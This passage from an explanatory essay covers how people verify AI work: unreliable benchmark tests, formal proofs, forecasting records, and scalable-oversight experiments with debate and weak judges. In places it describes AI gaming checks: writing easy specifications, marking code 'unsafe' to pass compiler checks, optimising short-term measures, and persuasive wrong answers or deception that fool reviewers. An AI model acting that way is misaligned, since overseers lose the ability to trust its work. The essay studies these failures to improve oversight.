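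That is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected. It selected problems that models fail, so the audit was suited to finding tests that are too strict. A test that is too lenient lets a faulty program pass, so the problem never appears on a list of failures. OpenAI also audited a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found fault with about 30% of the 731 tasks, or roughly 220.

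If the tests in benchmarks for comparing leading models are this unreliable, the tests that come with ordinary software may be no better. When an AI's code fails a test, the fault may be in the code or the test, and a person has to check what the program was supposed to do to find out which.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. In 2026 its developers used AI to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig code into Rust, another programming language, in 11 days. A reviewer who read 300 lines an hour for eight hours a day would need about 223 working days to read the original once, without comparing it with the translation.

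A port is easier to check than a new program of the same size, because people can compare it with the old program instead of deciding afresh what the right output is. They can give both versions the same input and look for differences, and they can run the old version's tests on the new one. But those tests cover only the behaviour that programmers thought to test, which may not include everything users depend on. Programmers also often write tests for mistakes they expect people to make, and a translation can introduce mistakes that nobody would have made while writing the original, such as overlooking a difference in how the two languages handle a number that is too large to store.

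Users also find problems in code after its release. When programmers learn that a change has caused trouble, they can revert it, which restores the earlier code. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues, published in July 2026, found that revert rates were flat. Developers would probably have reverted more AI-written changes if those changes had failed often and visibly, so this is some evidence against the fear that AI makes developers ship much more code that soon breaks.

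However, the revert rate can stay steady even if the share of faulty changes rises. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault and decide that undoing the change is the best remedy. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of those, for a revert rate of 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% but developers, with more code to look at, catch and revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%.

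| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that are faulty | 4% | 8% |
| Faulty changes that developers revert | 50% | 25% |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty changes that remain | 2% | 6% |

Developers may also repair a fault with a further change instead of reverting the original, and a security hole may do no visible damage for years. Even if the number of faults per change stays the same, a team that makes twice as many changes will have twice as many faults to find.

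### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification can cover every input at once. Programmers write a specification in a language such as Lean and then prove that the program meets it.

Sorting a list of numbers is a good example. A method called insertion sort starts with an empty list and adds the numbers one at a time, placing each directly before the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. To sort 3, 1 and 2, it builds [3], then [1, 3], then [1, 2, 3]. A proof that the method works needs two facts about a single insertion:

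- If the list was in order before the insertion, it is in order afterwards.
- The insertion adds the new number and leaves the others in the list.

The empty list is in order, and every insertion preserves the order, so the final list is in order however many numbers there are. The same kind of argument shows that it contains exactly the numbers that went in. Lean can check this argument once and establish the result for lists of any length, which no number of tests could do.

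A proof that code meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. A programmer in a hurry might require only that a sorting function's output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. Lean would accept the proof, even though the function returns [] for the input [3, 1, 3] instead of [1, 3, 3]. Further requirements rule out some wrong answers but let others through.

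| What the specification requires | A wrong answer that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | [ ] |
| It also has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also contains the same values as the input | [1, 1, 3] |
| It also contains each value as many times as the input does | None |

Even the last version of the specification doesn't limit how long the function may take, so a function that tries every arrangement until it finds one in order would pass. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 billion billion arrangements, and a computer that tried a billion a second could need 77 years. The specification also leaves open the order of items that tie. If the function sorts patients' records by age, two 60-year-olds could appear in either order, which might matter to a hospital that wants to see the earlier arrival first.

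As with a theorem, the reviewer can then read a short statement, here the two requirements for sorting, and ignore the code, however long it is. But the reviewer has to be someone other than the AI that wrote the code, or at least has to start from what people wanted, because an AI that writes both the program and its specification can succeed by choosing requirements that are easy to meet.

Large programs rarely have such a short specification. Bun has to run other people's JavaScript as they expect, and a complete description of that would be very long and have faults of its own. Programmers can still prove narrower properties. Rust's compiler, for instance, rejects code that might use memory after the program has released it, a common source of security holes. This automatic check covers every input, but programmers can exempt parts of a program from it by marking them "unsafe". An AI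 that struggles to pass the check could mark more of its code unsafe, so a reviewer with only a day to review half a million lines of Rust might do well to start with those parts.

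## Long-range forecasts and counterfactual estimates

Reviewers cannot check today whether an AI's forecast for 2040 is right, or whether it is right about what would have happened if a government had adopted a different policy. Careful reading doesn't settle these questions the way it can when reviewers have time to go through every line of an AI's code. People have to rely instead on the AI's record on questions whose answers can be checked, and it isn't obvious that a good record on those makes its forecasts and counterfactual estimates reliable.

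*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, contains a typical long-range forecast. He asked a system made by the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. After five minutes of research, it put the chance at 7%. One of its reasons was that the country doesn't routinely measure how many colds people catch, so even a real halving would be hard to demonstrate. People can't check the forecast before 2040, and without that data they may not be able to check it then either.

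### Questions that resolve within months

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants in the seasonal online forecasting contest had predicted things like the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies, likens such tournament results to exhibition matches.

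ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people who have been exceptionally accurate in past tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best AI model a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better), and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, which means only that the data don't rule out equal accuracy. If the top system, by Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For Google DeepMind's system, the figure was 14%.

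The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison with newer systems relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AIs with superforecasters' performance at a single point in the past. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute concedes that the extrapolation gets less reliable over time and has planned a new round with superforecasters.

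A more serious doubt is about where the accuracy comes from. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. ForecastBench shows entrants this price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August scored worse than the price they had been shown, so copying the price would have beaten them. None reliably beat the price after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

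AI systems do seem to add information beyond the human forecasts they have read. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than market prices on a harder set of questions. Combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, so the system must have had information that the prices did not reflect. Still, if part of an AI's accuracy comes from human forecasts it has read, its record is weaker evidence of how accurate it will be on questions that no competent human has forecast.

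### Testing on events that have already happened

Developers who don't want to wait even a few months can test an AI on past events, giving it only information from before they happened. But the AI may already know the outcomes from its training data. Telling it to ignore later events doesn't solve this, because language models can't reliably tell how recent each piece of their knowledge is, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains.

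*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes less obvious leaks. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a developer put the question to an AI in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be no. The AI could work this out without knowing anything about her health. In one published set of questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. Search engines also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, the results were mostly about American politics, although the date had no special connection with politics until the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

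Tests of this kind can also reward gambling. Suppose 100 questions all depend on one election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and gets a Brier score of 0.25, whoever wins. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if the result were certain, which gives a perfect score of 0 half the time and the worst possible score of 1 otherwise. If several AIs gamble and don't all back the same party, one of them will rank first, although gamblers' scores are on average twice as bad as the honest forecaster's.

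The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench avoid the leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet, but they can't fully avoid the problem of gambling, because events in the same few months often have common causes.

### Why a ten-year record takes more than ten years

Suppose testers want to know whether a forecaster answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly or only 80%. They set a pass mark between the two and count the right answers.

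| Number of questions | Pass mark | Chance that the 80% forecaster passes | Chance that the 90% forecaster fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 21% | 32% |
| 100 | 86 | 8% | 7% |

With 20 questions the test will often give the wrong verdict. With 100 it is fairly reliable, provided the questions are independent.

Testers can easily score an AI on 100 questions that resolve within a season. In the first months of 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. But if testers put 100 ten-year questions to an AI today, they will have to wait until late 2036 for the result, and it will describe a system that developers replaced years earlier. People will then want to know how far to trust the AI systems of 2036 on questions about 2046.

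The ten-year questions are unlikely to be independent, either. A war or a pandemic could upset dozens of forecasts at once. The formula that gives the number of independent judges in a panel of AIs works for questions too. If the correlation between errors is only 0.1, then 100 questions are worth

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1)

or about nine independent ones. Adding more questions hardly helps, because with this correlation even a million are worth fewer than ten. Testers would need results from several different decades.

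Testing ten-year forecasts on past events, rather than waiting ten years for results, would require an AI with no information from after 2016. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander calls an AI stripped of all modern knowledge the dream set-up for such a test. Developers could train one on old text alone, but it would have less training data than current systems, and its forecasting record might not apply to them.

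### Human forecasts over decades

People have made long-range forecasts for much longer than AIs have, so their record might show how quickly accuracy declines over longer periods. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for such a record for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and reported mostly negative findings in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000 could mean one universal vaccine or wide use of several. Others are precise but still hard to check. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000, but the two sources that Muehlhauser's researchers found gave substantially different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also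 rarely stated probabilities, and there was usually no simple alternative method to compare their forecasts with.

The best evidence comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock put to experts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers of 13 people from 1988 and 34 from 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave the probability that particular borders would change. For comparison, the study includes a hypothetical forecaster whose probability is always the actual frequency of such changes in the period, which nobody could have known beforehand. The table gives the average Brier scores.

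| Subject | Years ahead | Hypothetical forecaster | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts did well even at 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't. On borders, experts did no better than other well-informed people. Both groups had errors about a third smaller than the hypothetical forecaster's at five years, but only about an eighth smaller at 25. Accuracy faded faster on borders, where expertise gave no advantage. If this pattern is general, people could use early results to guess which long-range forecasts will be accurate, but two subjects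 are too few to establish it.

The nuclear result also depends on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their status during the period. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately picked subjects that change slowly, and they acknowledge that they posed easy questions in a calm period of history.

Their forecasts about nuclear war show how much a record can depend on one event. In 1997 the experts on nuclear proliferation put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts at 13%. No nuclear weapon was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73 (lower is better), and people would now think the non-experts had better judgement. For the century to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same probability, 40% and 42%, so even someone who knew which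 group to trust would learn little about the risk.

Forecasting habits that work for short-range questions may cause errors on long-range ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* (2023) gives the example of assuming that things will change more slowly than people expect, which is usually right over the next few months but may be wrong over the next few decades. This assumption may already be failing for AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the seven Clay prize problems that year. In September, OpenAI announced its proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20, so one miss proves little, but Alexander describes a run of such underestimates. Errors about AI progress could affect many other long-range forecasts. For example,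 FutureSearch's system described halving colds by 2040 as an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration".

Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over AI in forecasts that look years ahead. Capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

### Forecasting in a simulated world

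Researchers can avoid the wait by asking about a simulated world that runs faster than the real one. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, trade and fight. They gave AI models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about its state at later turns, such as whether one civilisation would have more than 25 cities by turn 240. They then let the game continue and scored the answers.

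For questions 30 turns ahead, nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205. The score was 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, so on average the models did better than that at 30 turns and worse at the two longer horizons. They answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so they had understood the reports. A related analysis found that the models were also overconfident. On the longest horizons, about half of the civilisations' treasuries ended up below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts.

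Anyone who had seen only the models' 30-turn scores would have overrated their 150-turn forecasts. This is direct evidence that a good short-range record does not always hold at longer range. But the game has fixed rules and computer-controlled players, and the models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were not the latest. Their ranking in the game also correlated only moderately with their ranking on real events (0.43 across 30 models).

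### What would have happened otherwise

People can eventually check a ten-year forecast against what happened, if anyone records it, but they can never do this for a *counterfactual estimate*, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different.

Statisticians describe the difficulty in terms of *potential outcomes*. A patient who might take a drug has two, one if she takes it and one if she doesn't, and the drug's effect on her is the difference between them. Doctors can observe only one of these outcomes, because she either takes the drug or doesn't. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

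A trial avoids this problem for average effects. Researchers give the drug to a random half of the patients and compare the two groups, which otherwise differ only by chance. If half of each group recovers, the drug may do nothing, or it may help half of the patients and harm the other half. The table sorts 100 patients by their potential outcomes.

| Type of patient | Drug does nothing | Drug helps half and harms half |
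|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50 | 0 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 0 | 50 |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0 | 50 |
| Doesn't recover either way | 50 | 0 |
| Recoveries if everyone takes the drug | 50 | 50 |
| Recoveries if nobody takes the drug | 50 | 50 |

Suppose a patient took a drug and recovered, and an AI tells her she would have recovered anyway. A trial of the drug, however large, can produce the same overall recovery rates whether the AI is right or wrong. Researchers might learn more if they found a trait that distinguishes the patients, such as a gene that only those who recover on the drug have.

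When a drug has a large effect, a trial limits how many patients it could have helped or harmed. Suppose 90 out of 100 patients recover with the drug and 20 out of 100 without it. Only 10 patients in 100 fail to recover on the drug, so it harms at most 10. It must help 70 more patients than it harms, so it helps between 70 and 80. Of the 90 who recover on the drug, between 78% and 89% wouldn't have recovered without it. If an AI told all 90 that the drug had made no difference, the trial would show that the AI was wrong about most of them, but not which ones.

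A single historical event has no comparison group. In 2022, Tetlock and colleagues tried to judge how easily the history of nuclear weapons since 1997 could have gone differently. After consulting colleagues, they found only one alternative at least moderately plausible, that Iran had built a bomb. They could recalculate the forecasters' scores for a world in which Iran had one, but they cannot determine by observation how likely that world was. An AI making the same estimate would have the same problem, even if it knew far more history.

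### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models have done well at predicting averages, which people can check. In 2024 Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *AI Forecasting*, collected 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects and about 105,000 American participants. Such experiments show different groups different texts and compare their answers to the same questions. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each text, and Hewitt and colleagues calculated the effects from the simulated answers. These effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Accuracy stayed high for unpublished experiments, whose results GPT-4 could not have read. *Nature* has since published the study, and Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology describes the predictions as surprisingly good.

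A model's predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If three messages really change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is double the real effect. Someone could use these predictions to choose the most persuasive message, but not to decide whether a campaign was worth its cost.

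These results support other estimates of the same kind, such as how a similar audience would react, on average, to a message nobody has tried. They provide little evidence about how one person would have voted if she had seen the message. They also don't show that a model can estimate what a change in the law would do over ten years, when people, companies and courts have time to adapt.

Alexander reports that, about a year before his post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. He says the AIs did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement but think AIs are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

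In Freeciv, researchers can observe both outcomes by saving a game and playing on from the same point with and without one change. Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic in one test and gave a civilisation 500 extra gold in another. All nine models did slightly better on average when told about the change, but Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations. The result of playing each version only once can also depend on luck, so they suggest playing from the same start many times and measuring how often each outcome occurs. Nobody can replay the real world this way. If AIs learned to answer such questions well in many different simulations, people would have some reason to take their estimates about real policies more seriously, though the simulations would all lack whatever their designers left out.

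### Early signs and natural experiments

One substitute for a distant answer is an early indicator. Suppose an AI breaks down the 7% forecast about colds as follows. It gives a 40% chance that regulators approve an effective vaccine by 2033. If they do, it gives a 15% chance that colds halve by 2040, and if they don't, about 1.7%. Together these make

0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.017 ≈ 0.07.

In 2033 people can check the first part, and if the AI has made many forecasts about drug approvals, they can learn whether it predicts them well. They still won't know whether it was right about the 15%, which depends on how many people use the vaccine and how long it protects them. Indicators therefore help most when the early steps are the uncertain ones. Between 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute used risks from advanced AI to test "conditional trees", a method of finding useful questions about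 long-term uncertainties.

People can also use a short-term measure as a substitute for the long-term outcome. A trial can show within weeks that a nasal spray reduces the amount of virus in people's noses, but colds won't become much rarer if most people stop using the spray by spring. An AI that knows its users will judge it by the short-term measure may also recommend whatever improves that measure, whether or not the long-term outcome improves.

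Natural experiments can sometimes replace a trial that nobody could run. For example, they can test some predictions about jailed suspects when a court assigns cases at random to two judges, one stricter than the other.

| Per 100 suspects | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Jailed | 30 | 50 |
| Released | 70 | 50 |
| Released and reoffended | 14 | 8 |

If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the extra 20 suspects she releases account for the extra six who reoffend. So about 30% of the suspects whom only the strict judge would jail reoffend when free. If an AI had put the figure at 80%, people would know it was wrong, even though its claim was about suspects the strict judge had jailed.

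The method works only if the assignment is random and the judges agree on whom to release first. It also provides no evidence about the 30 suspects in every 100 whom both judges would jail. Those are probably the ones people most fear releasing, and an AI could be badly wrong about them without anyone finding out.

### Conditional markets

A conditional market lets people bet on what will happen if some condition is met. For example, they can bet on whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. If the Democrats lose, the market cancels the bets and returns the money. Comparing the price of these bets with the price of bets conditional on a Democratic loss seems to show what difference the election result makes to the economy.

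Alexander explains that a bad economy can help the opposition win and then last into the following year, so bad economies will follow opposition victories even if those victories do no harm. To see how large this bias can be, suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad at the time of an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is bad and 20% of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, the economy has a 90% chance of staying as it is for another year.

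Among opposition victories, then, the economy was already bad 80% of the time. The chance that it is bad a year later is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

After government victories, it is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

A perfectly accurate market would price a bad economy at 74 cents on the dollar if the opposition wins and 26 cents if it loses, even if the election result has no effect on the economy. A trader who set the two prices equal for that reason would lose money. AI forecasters that developers train or select by their scores on conditional questions have the same incentive to report correlations rather than causal effects.

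People can remove the bias by comparing cases that start from the same conditions. For example, if the economy is bad before the election, the chance that it is bad a year later is 90% whoever wins. Experts told Alexander that AIs could extend this to many factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster to assess but not for an AI, and at least one company already tries something similar. The method fails if an important factor is missing, and the AI can't show that its list is complete. Alexander knows of no study of how well the method works.

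Long horizons create another problem for markets. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a bet that is certain to pay a dollar in ten years is worth only about 68 cents today. Unless the market pays interest on their stakes, a price of 68 cents could mean that traders are certain.

The bias in conditional prices would disappear if chance decided whether the condition was met. A government undecided between two ways of teaching children to read could toss a coin in each school district and let people bet on the exam results under each method. The economy, the parents and everything else would then be the same on average for both methods, so any difference between accurate prices would reflect the teaching. This would also be a trial, so the government could compare its results with the forecasts of traders and AIs. But a government can't toss a coin to decide a national election, or a policy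 it adopted ten years ago.

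## Experiments with judges who know less than the AI

When events won't show in time whether an AI's claim is true, people have to judge it by the evidence and arguments they can get, much of which may come from that AI or another one. Researchers can measure how often people judge correctly only on questions whose answers somebody already knows.

Cotra proposed the standard design, *sandwiching*, in 2021. It is named for its use of a model whose ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of specialists. Suppose people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good and discredited research. They may question the model however they like but can't consult doctors or the medical literature. Once they are satisfied with the advice, doctors grade it. These people are in the position everyone would be in if AI knew more than any specialist,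 except that doctors can tell them afterwards how well they did.

### People with a chatbot

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they can't judge unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest such method, letting people chat with the model. The researchers marked the answers against an existing key instead of hiring specialists to do it.

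One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. Another group had five minutes to answer questions about a story about 5,000 words long, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
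| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. Some of their methods were sensible ways to question an unreliable source. In the story task, they asked the AI for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the text. In the exam task, they asked for separate facts before asking for the answer, or asked about each option as a true-or-false question in a fresh conversation to see whether the AI contradicted itself.

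This was a small first trial, with results from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues left out one person in each group who had done too well without help to count as a non-specialist. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, so people could learn which methods worked. Nobody could give people that feedback on claims beyond human expertise. On the 84 exam questions where the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

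### What the judges already knew

People may have beaten the AI without being good at judging its answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026, reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people who ended up right had sent the AI 4.5 messages on average, and people who ended up wrong had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the AI had caused the improvement, people who sent more messages should have been right more often.

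Recchia and colleagues suggest that people mostly followed a simpler rule, answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the AI's answer. This rule can make a person more accurate than the AI even if she never assesses its arguments. As an invented example, suppose she knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, she gets 40% + 60% × 0.25, or 55%. Suppose also that the AI is right 65% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she uses her own answer when she has one and the AI's when she doesn't, she gets 40% + 60% × 0.65, or 79%, which is 14 points higher than the AI's score.

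Her advantage depends on knowing things that the AI gets wrong. If a later model also correctly answers the 40% of questions she knows, and still gets 65% of the rest right, it scores 79% without her and she adds nothing. As models learn more of what people know, the rule stops helping, and it never helps anyone judge a claim that only the AI understands.

This evidence is indirect. People probably talk longer about hard questions, so wrong answers could be more common after longer conversations even if talking helped. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern in the story task, where people could check the AI's quotations against the text. This may have let them contribute something other than prior knowledge.

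### Judging a debate

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters to test the debates that Irving and colleagues had proposed. Judges received hard questions about science-fiction stories, with two possible answers to each, but could not read the stories. Two copies of a model that had read the story each argued for a different answer over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text, so judges knew which quotations were genuine.

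For comparison, other judges heard from a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. A third set of judges had no help.

| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Guessing would give 50%. Human judges of debates came close to the 89% that people achieve on such questions when they can read the story, although Khan and colleagues expect readers to score higher than that on the questions they selected. Judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. Judges most often went wrong because the AI defending the right answer made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations.

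These are the best results for assisted judges in any of the experiments. Earlier studies with human debaters had found no benefit from debates of one or two turns. But the debaters' only advantage over the judges was that they had read the story, and the judges could rely on the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right. Judges have no equivalent of a verified quotation when an AI's claim rests on something that nobody can look up.

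*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, using weaker models in place of human judges. Debate outperformed a single adviser on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned a side to argue.

A real AI doesn't choose its answers at random, though, and this changes the comparison. Suppose judges accept 95% of an adviser's correct answers and reject 61% of its wrong ones. If the adviser is wrong half the time, they score 78%, like the human judges in the story experiment. If it picks its own answers and is right 90% of the time, the same judges score

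0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.61 = 0.916

or about 92%. They would now do better than judges who score 88% in debates. But they would still accept 39% of the adviser's wrong answers, whereas judges of debates, if they did equally well whichever side the AI favoured, would accept only 12%.

Recchia and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern when the AI chose its own side. Debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy. It helped judges when the AI was wrong but hurt them when it was right. A user who only wants to be right as often as possible may therefore do just as well by trusting a good AI, but the cases in which the AI is wrong matter more to someone trying to find its mistakes.

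### When judges expect the AI to be right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which people knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". This is closer to ordinary use than having an adviser that is wrong half the time. The two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the AI's first answer.

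The most informative questions are the 192 that the AI got wrong, one per person. People ended up with the right answer to 72 of them, or 37.5%. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the AI gave the right answer this time. In 40, people caught it in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. So questioning an AI can expose a mistake, but it did so in only about a fifth of the 192 cases. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver, or against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other.

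Half of the people first read an argument by the AI for each of the two answers. Overall, they were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. They did significantly better than the others on the questions the AI got wrong, which resembles the result for debates between models. But this comparison wasn't part of the experiment's original plan, and the probabilities they gave were slightly less accurate overall than the others'.

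#### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In the second experiment, people had internet access and much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers read a worked answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

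The group with the research questions scored 73% and the other group 74%. Neither did better than someone would have by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Ten more people, who used only web searches and never saw an AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had read the AI's answers. Ten people outside the randomised trial are too few to show that the AI's answers did harm, but their scores give no sign that the answers helped.

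People were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Confidence also rose among people who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. People may have trusted the conclusion more each time they confirmed any part of the answer.

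One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. It asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options were identical except that one used *klaku* and the other *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, explaining that *krixa* means "scream". A careful checker would look up those two words. But one of GPT-4's six suggestions was to check whether the opening words mean "At the funeral, I". Both options begin with those words, so confirming their meaning wouldn't help anyone choose between the two, though it might well make the AI seem more reliable. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions would lead a non-specialist in a useful direction.

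People can become surer of a wrong answer without being biased, because good reasoners sometimes find misleading evidence. But over many wrong answers, a person who weighed the evidence properly should become less confident on average. GPT-4 gave only 12 wrong answers, so unhelpful websites might explain some of the result. People did gain less confidence in the wrong answers than in the right ones.

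Judges might have the same bias before they see any answer. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth about sharing human goals. The evaluator can guess what the model will claim, knows that it is usually right about other things, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true. A judge in this position would already lean towards one side before a debate about the question began.

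In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better using a scalable oversight method than consulting a leading model that chose its own answer. The models in their experiments are now old. Newer ones might write more useful research questions, but they also make fewer mistakes, which gives people more reason to expect the next answer to be right.

### Convincing and correct

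If judges accept whatever sounds convincing, their accuracy depends on whether correct answers sound more convincing than wrong ones. Khan and colleagues tested this by having one model write up to 16 versions of an argument and another pick the version most likely to persuade the judge. The judges in this part of the study were also models.

With a single adviser, this selection made judges less accurate. Advisers became more persuasive whichever answer they defended, but those defending the wrong answer improved more. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, leaving more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. In debates, the same selection made judges more accurate, because debaters defending the right answer improved more than their opponents.

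In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training the AI made human reviewers more likely to approve its wrong answers. As in the single-adviser setup, one AI made its case and nobody replied. The debate results suggest a remedy, but so far they apply only to AIs that quote from a text, and Khan and colleagues doubt whether they would carry over to models that set out to deceive.

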